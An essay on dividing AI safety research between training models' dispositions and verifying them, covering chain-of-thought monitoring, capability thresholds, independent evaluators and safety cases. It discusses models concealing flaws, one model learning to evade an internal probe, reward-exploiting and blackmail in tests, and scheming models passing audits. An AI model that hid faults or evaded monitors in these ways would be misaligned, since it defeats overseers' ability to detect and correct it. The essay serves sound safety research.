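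Two days later, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay on the company's website, Jakub Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026). *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes it at length. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", which is about as direct a statement on the binding limit as anyone has made. He gives several reasons why reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable:

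- Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

The loss would be large, because OpenAI has found that monitors that see only a model's actions and final answers do far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki still hopes to improve monitoring, for example by training monitors that can also see the model's internal activity. The commentary suggests that he leaves out some possible causes of the decline, including changes to the models' design and the amount of writing about monitoring in their training data. If it is right, some of the decline results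 from developers' own choices, and they could avoid part of it.

Pachocki calls alignment the core problem of AI research, and says that no company has solved either alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI similarly says that it isolates its models during training because it cannot yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm. The company relies on monitoring partly because its training methods are not good enough to make monitoring unnecessary.

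By November, OpenAI was proposing to limit capability itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by Pachocki, suggests that developers agree on a level they will not pass until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He would measure the level mainly by log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses. For a text of N tokens it is:

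log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower score. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from about 37% for the first model to 47% for the second. Pachocki expects more important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and says he does not know what they will be.

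On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed principles for shared standards among AI developers. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, call for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, with the limits able to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They say the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On that view, shaping would not be enough on its own, however well it worked. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman named both monitorability and alignment as the immediate limits on progress.

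According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. Perplexity is an incomplete measure. Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies, and that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more.

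A monitorability standard is also weak as a first condition because a model can have readable reasoning and still have bad intentions. A company that meets the standard must still decide what to do when the monitor finds a problem. If training cannot then produce a better model, shaping becomes the binding limit.

### Expecting both to succeed, or neither

Garriga-Alonso expects neither limit to bind for long, because he thinks developers can learn from repeated failures. This works only if the failures are visible and none is catastrophic. A commentator who posts as QC once held a loosely similar hope, that a model might become good by default if it learnt to play a good character. In a post quoted in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, QC writes that the break-in at Hugging Face ended that hope.

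Google DeepMind's main statement of its approach, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), does not single out one limit. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first uses better training and AI-assisted oversight to produce an aligned model. The second uses monitoring and restricted access to reduce the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. But two defences are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons, and a model whose work people can't judge could defeat both the oversight used to train it and the monitoring used to contain it. Nanda's case for combining several imperfect checks also depends on the checks failing for different reasons.

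Redwood Research is best known for work on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of a model that may be misaligned. Its essays suggest that companies' willingness to act on a warning may also be in short supply. Control postpones the problem of misalignment but doesn't remove it. Hubinger treats control as a second layer of defence that lets people use an automated researcher for longer, at least for some range of capabilities.

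Others expect neither kind of research to be ready. In the same commentary, Michael L. Chen predicts that very important organisations will soon run highly capable agents that are hard to monitor and whose alignment is doubtful. Nikola Jurkovic sees no good reason to expect that anyone will be able to align or control the first superintelligences, and thinks that stopping the race to build them should be a top priority. Both forecasts depend on companies continuing at their present pace. OpenAI showed that companies can slow down when it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but Altman and Brockman say that the pause did hurt OpenAI competitively and that they did not know whether other companies were applying similar standards.

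### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes down to four predictions about AI systems. Some people in the table answered a question only indirectly, through what they recommend or worry about.

| Question | Leaning towards yes | Leaning towards no | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will models hide their flaws well? | Hubinger, Mowshowitz, Pachocki | Davidson | Carlsmith |
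| Will evidence from internals degrade more slowly than evidence from behaviour? | Hubinger | | Nanda |
| Can trusted weaker models check stronger ones? | Davidson, Leike | Greenblatt, for models far beyond human ability | Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues |
| Will capability grow too fast for safety research to keep up? | Pachocki, Jurkovic | Garriga-Alonso | Leike, Carlsmith |

When models do not hide their flaws, tests will keep finding those flaws, and developers will mainly need training that removes them. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-6.1 Astra. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI involved some concealment, but it was not very skillful. These incidents include only cases that somebody caught, so they cannot show how often a model has hidden something successfully.

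Pachocki's warning and Hubinger's hope about the durability of internal evidence are compatible. Pachocki describes the decline of the chain of thought, which is text that a model writes and can learn to control, while Hubinger is talking about the computations underneath. The results so far do not clearly favour Hubinger. In AuditBench, tools that use internals slightly hindered the auditor when models hid their behaviour well, and the model that Wong and colleagues trained against a probe learnt to evade it. But neither experiment tested his prediction that greater capability alone will not make internals harder to read. Researchers could test it by planting the same flaw in increasingly capable models and applying the same tools to each. If he is wrong, verification could become a limit that more verification research would not ease.

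Whether weaker models can check stronger ones matters most for the automated-researcher plan, because each generation has to clear the next. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Smaller steps between generations should make each check easier, but they require more checks. Twenty steps with a 1% error rate carry almost the same risk, so smaller steps help only if halving the step cuts the error rate by more than half. Once a scheming model has been cleared, the remaining assessments are no longer independent, because that model will help write them.

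The pace of progress affects all the other answers. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. Leike is more hopeful about solving alignment but also warns that automated AI research could leave little time to do it. In that case, time would be the first limit to bind, before either shaping or verification, and the most useful measures might be those that give researchers more time. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach assumes that capability will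 not jump far ahead without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort, which would give developers some warning, but AI systems that do the research themselves could supply that increase very quickly.

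## How to divide research effort between the two

Nobody can yet say which of these forecasts is right, but people still have to choose what to work on and what to fund. Their options differ, so they could agree on the facts and still have good reasons to do different things. A laboratory can retrain its own models and decide whether to release them. A public or charitable funder can pay for work that no company would fund, but it cannot give anyone access to a company's models. An individual researcher can choose an employer and work on one or two problems at a time.

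### What is known about the present division

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts about 800 links by research agenda and gives the number of outputs, mainly papers and blog posts, that it lists for each. It does not count shaping and verification separately, so the table groups the agendas by their main purpose. The grouping is rough and leaves out work on control, capabilities and theory.

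| Purpose | Agendas included | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Alignment during and after pretraining, character training, model specifications, inoculation prompting, training data, safer reinforcement learning, using models to align other models | 99 |
| Verification | Red-teaming, tests for deception, scheming and similar traits, chain-of-thought monitoring, lie detectors and other checks on internals | 179 |
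| General interpretability | Reverse engineering, sparse autoencoders, tracing behaviour to training data | 141 |

Verification seems to be ahead, but 57 of its 179 outputs are red-teaming, and some of that work is about how to attack models rather than what they are disposed to do. Excluding all red-teaming, verification has 122 outputs and shaping has 99.

Staffing estimates suggest the opposite. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. The post-training teams at most laboratories do this work. Typical research agendas have far fewer people. *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a page on the review's website, estimates that 2 to 20 people study how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. A company's training staff may publish very little, so they hardly appear in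 a count of papers.

Neither measure is precise. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they mostly captured work that was already easy to write up. A commenter reported that one section listed papers that do not exist, although the table above does not use that section.

There seems to be no public count of how companies or funders divide their money between shaping and verification. The largest stated sum is for verification. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that would average at least $400 million a year, but the money covers red-teaming and tests of safeguards as well as alignment. Without a matching figure for training research, nobody can calculate the ratio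 between the two.

### Marginal return

In principle, each unit of effort should go wherever it reduces risk most. In the earlier odds calculation, 20% of models were unsafe and the audit missed 40% of those, so 8% of all models were unsafe but passed. Suppose it takes 10 researcher-years to halve the unsafe share and 20 to halve the miss rate, and that each further halving of either takes twice as much effort as the last. These effort figures are illustrative, and the table counts only completed halvings.

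| Use of 50 researcher-years | Unsafe share | Miss rate | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on shaping | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| All on verification | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 30 on shaping, 20 on verification | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Shaping takes less effort at first, but a manager who put everything into it would do worse than one who switched to verification after the second halving. After that point, the next halving takes 40 researcher-years in either area, so it no longer matters much which one the next researcher joins.

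Real managers do not know these costs. For visible faults, the evidence favours shaping. Simple changes to training nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and automated researchers made progress on every failure they tried to fix. For faults that a model hides, hardly any evidence exists either way, because nobody can count how many remain after better training or a better audit.

### Neglect and commercial incentive

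Neglected work is attractive because the easiest discoveries may still be available. In the figures above, verification looks neglected by staff count and shaping by paper count, so neglect is a weak guide to choosing between the two as a whole. A more useful question is which work companies have no reason to fund.

A company profits from shaping that its customers notice, but checking can cost it money. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they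 feared leaks of trade secrets. This is fairly good evidence that companies left to themselves will do too little of the checking that could delay a release or embarrass them.

But some verification sells well. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's evaluation pilot, where its main job is to monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers debug their models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Some shaping, however, has no obvious customer, because it removes faults that users would never see.

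Companies have a commercial incentive to pay for debugging tools and improvements in everyday behaviour, and will probably do so without outside funding. Funders therefore have much more reason to support independent checks and training against hidden faults.

### Access to weights and training

Only an AI lab can change how its largest models are trained, or follow a disposition as it develops during a training run. Outsiders can develop methods for both verifying and shaping dispositions on freely available models, as researchers did with AuditBench and much of the work on inoculation prompting, but they cannot use those models to find out whether a particular commercial model is safe.

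In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's pilot followed in November. The table combines the terms reported by CNA, Mowshowitz and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

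| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
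| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce, a research laboratory, at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models used only inside the company |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to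 staff it has not already approved. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the assessment's terms with METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

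Laboratory staff have better access, which helps them in both kinds of work, but most of all in training. Outsiders can more easily be independent. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, but also that there is no settled system for funding them. A public or charitable funder could pay them without creating a conflict of interest. The terms of evaluators' access are well documented, but it is too early to know how much they affect what evaluators find.

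### Automation and time to mature

If AI agents can do one kind of work cheaply, people should move to the work that agents do badly. Agents are already good at improving training when they have a clear score to aim for. They can also run audits, but their judgement about the results is less reliable. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site investigating OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote in a post quoted by Mother Jones that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

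This suggests putting more computing power into shaping and more human time into verification, particularly into designing tests and weighing their results. The evidence is moderate at best, because the training experiments used small models and known failures, and the investigation was a single case done in a hurry. Agents' judgement may also improve soon.

Shaping usually produces results sooner. A developer can put a better dataset into its next model, whereas a single model organism for auditing can take months to build. Verification can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Training methods may stop working too, but until then the developer gets a better model from them.

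Verification methods are slow to develop, so someone who expects dangerous models within months might prefer a shaping method that works now to a half-built verification method. If dangerous models are several years away, that slowness is a reason to start on verification early. This criterion has the weakest evidence of the six because it depends almost entirely on a forecast of when dangerous models will arrive.

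### How safety cases create demand for verification

A company has little commercial reason to look for faults that could delay its product, unless it cannot continue without evidence that the product is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists suggested practices, including manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI described a wider process in which a model must pass a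 safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

Anthropic's policy once promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, several of which METR has reviewed. Political commitments add to the demand. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its outside assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

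The amount of good verification this produces depends on who can reject a case. A company that writes and approves its own case has a reason to fund the cheapest evidence that looks convincing. An outside evaluator who can publish an unfavourable finding gives the company a reason to fund better evidence. But none of the arrangements above gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for AI with those in older industries. In aviation and Britain's nuclear industry, engineers develop the safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design to reduce the risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers have mostly tried to justify a finished model at deployment. They argue that an aircraft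 is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

They also find faults in how the arguments fit together. One framework cites evidence for its claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't argue why the evidence supports the claim. Elsewhere, researchers divide the case into parts, such as one for pretraining, which makes it easy to miss how a decision at one stage affects another. The danger is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided. Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for similar reasons and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

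Their critique also strengthens the case for shaping research. A developer that has to explain why its training should produce a safe model needs to know which training choices reduce which hazards, and why, and an audit of the finished model cannot supply that knowledge. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the criticism by asking for documentation during training, but it still starts after many important decisions about the model's design and data have been made.

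### Whether present evidence could fill a safety case

The engineers with the cluster software would want an argument that their model will not hide a backdoor in code nobody can review. The four claims Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI would be a reasonable outline for that argument.

| Claim | Evidence a developer could offer now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of data, rewards and changes to training | A reliable way to predict which training produces hidden goals |
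| Strong tests do not provoke it | Audits and red-teaming | Known detection rates for natural flaws, not only implanted ones |
| It has not happened in internal use | Monitoring records | Evidence about situations in which the model expects nobody to check |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Tests of monitorability | Reliable detection when the training rewards were flawed |

Even a good answer to all four would concern the model more than the system the company installs. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as:

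B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is the software around it (including its prompt, memory and tools), and C is the context, such as who uses it and who oversees it. Two hospitals could use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. In one, the model answers at once, while in the other the software makes it ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines first. Researchers who test only M cannot distinguish the two systems, although one is clearly safer.

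Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined 16 alignment benchmarks and found none that scored whether a model helps its users check its answers. When they gave three advanced models the same instructions to support checking, one model's score rose to the maximum and another's did not change. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with its successor. The benchmarks mostly measure ordinary usefulness and accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about hidden goals. But a safety case would have to deal with the same gap between a tested model and an installed system.

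Present evidence is probably enough for a modest safety case, for a model that does limited work in a sealed environment where its worst mistake would be tolerable. Much of that case would rest on the restrictions. The evidence could not support the engineers' claim, which depends on what the model does in code that controls access to everything else, when nobody can check. Existing sketches of safety cases, including the one based on debate, also leave essential assumptions unproven. The gaps in the table are still useful to a funder, because each marks a specific piece of research that a developer would need before making a stronger claim.

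### Three levels of difficulty

The best division also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Hubinger, uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. He thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close.

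In the easy case, models' faults show in their behavior, and fairly simple training removes them. Most additional effort should then go to shaping, because existing tests find more faults than developers have fixed. Verification would still have to keep up with new kinds of work, such as tasks that last for days, but ordinary tests and monitoring would be enough.

If alignment is hard but tractable, models become good at hiding their faults, but better methods could still find and correct them. Trial and error then stops working because developers can no longer see the errors. Most additional effort should therefore go to verification, so that training has a reliable target. Hubinger suggests building model organisms whose flaws only interpretability can detect, and then practising how to fix those flaws.

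Shaping would still matter in this scenario, mainly as a margin of safety. Hubinger wants to teach a model about all the good traits developers want it to have, then train it on the ones that are easiest to check. The others might follow without direct training. He takes the idea from the hidden-objective experiment, where Claude also exploited errors it had not been directly trained to exploit. Nobody knows whether good traits would spread as readily, or whether they would survive long training that rewards something else.

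**If the problem is beyond current methods**, neither better training nor better checks would make a very capable model safe in the time available. More research of the usual kind would help little, and a successful check might even do harm if it persuaded a company to continue. Verification would still be useful for producing evidence of failure clear enough for companies and governments to act on. The rest of the effort should go to gaining time and to basic theory.

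| | Laboratory | Funder | Individual researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Mostly training, with enough testing to notice when an old fault returns | Independent checks that companies fix what they find, and other risks from AI | A training team, or tests for long tasks |
| Hard but tractable | Checks kept out of training, study of internals, rehearsals on model organisms | Independent evaluators, more realistic test models, training against hidden faults | Auditing methods on open models, or a job with an outside evaluator |
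| Beyond current methods | No further increases in capability | Public demonstrations of failure, ways to enforce a pause, theory | Demonstrations of failure, or theory |

The laboratory's best division changes most between the rows. A funder has a reason to support independent checking in all three rows, since companies are unlikely to pay for enough of it. Individual researchers may do best to follow their own skills unless the difference in need is large. Someone who is excellent at designing training data could easily contribute more there than as a mediocre auditor, even if verification is scarcer.

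### Finding out how hard alignment is

Because the three scenarios call for different plans, it may be worth finding out first which one is real. One measure of difficulty is the number of years it would take to build human-level AI if developers waited until they were over 95% confident that it was safe, divided by the number it would take at the present pace. If the present pace would take five years, a ratio of 1.2 means a delay of one year, and a ratio of 3 means a delay of ten. Companies might agree voluntarily to wait one year, but a ten-year delay would almost certainly require government involvement.

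The next table shows how much such knowledge could help. All its numbers are invented, including the probabilities of the three scenarios. The cells give the chance of avoiding disaster under each plan.

| Plan | Easy (40%) | Hard but tractable (40%) | Beyond current methods (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shaping | 95% | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Mostly verification | 90% | 65% | 15% | 65% |
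| Mostly slowing down | 85% | 50% | 40% | 62% |

Without knowing the scenario, the best plan is verification, with a 65% chance of success. Knowing the scenario would let researchers choose the best plan in each column, raising the average to 72%. Learning only whether the problem was beyond current methods would raise it to 70%, and learning only whether it was easy would raise it to 67%. On these numbers, researchers should look first for signs of the worst case. The knowledge would help only if it arrived in time and researchers changed their plans because of it.

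Measuring how hard alignment is may be easier than solving it. People who expect it to be hard usually have particular failures in mind, such as long-term training producing an agent that fakes good behaviour, and researchers can look for early forms of these failures in weaker models. For example, in early 2024 Hubinger gave a 5% to 10% chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He has since lowered that to 1% to 5%, because much larger models still act as predictors of text rather than as agents with their own goals.

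The strongest objection is that the decisive failures may not appear until models are at least about as capable as people. Researchers could then spend years on weaker models, find nothing alarming, and wrongly conclude that the problem was easy. Success at removing visible faults could mislead them in the same way. Studies of how hard alignment is are therefore more informative when people with opposing views agree beforehand on what each side expects to see, especially if the results could contradict the optimists' predictions before models become dangerous.

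Such a study would use both kinds of research. To test Hubinger's main worry, for example, a team could train models on long business tasks with varying rewards, then examine the models' internals and run held-out tests to find out whether any had acquired goals of their own. An AI laboratory is best equipped to do this, but it has a commercial interest in the result. A funder could pay for smaller versions of the study on open models and require the researchers to publish whatever they found.
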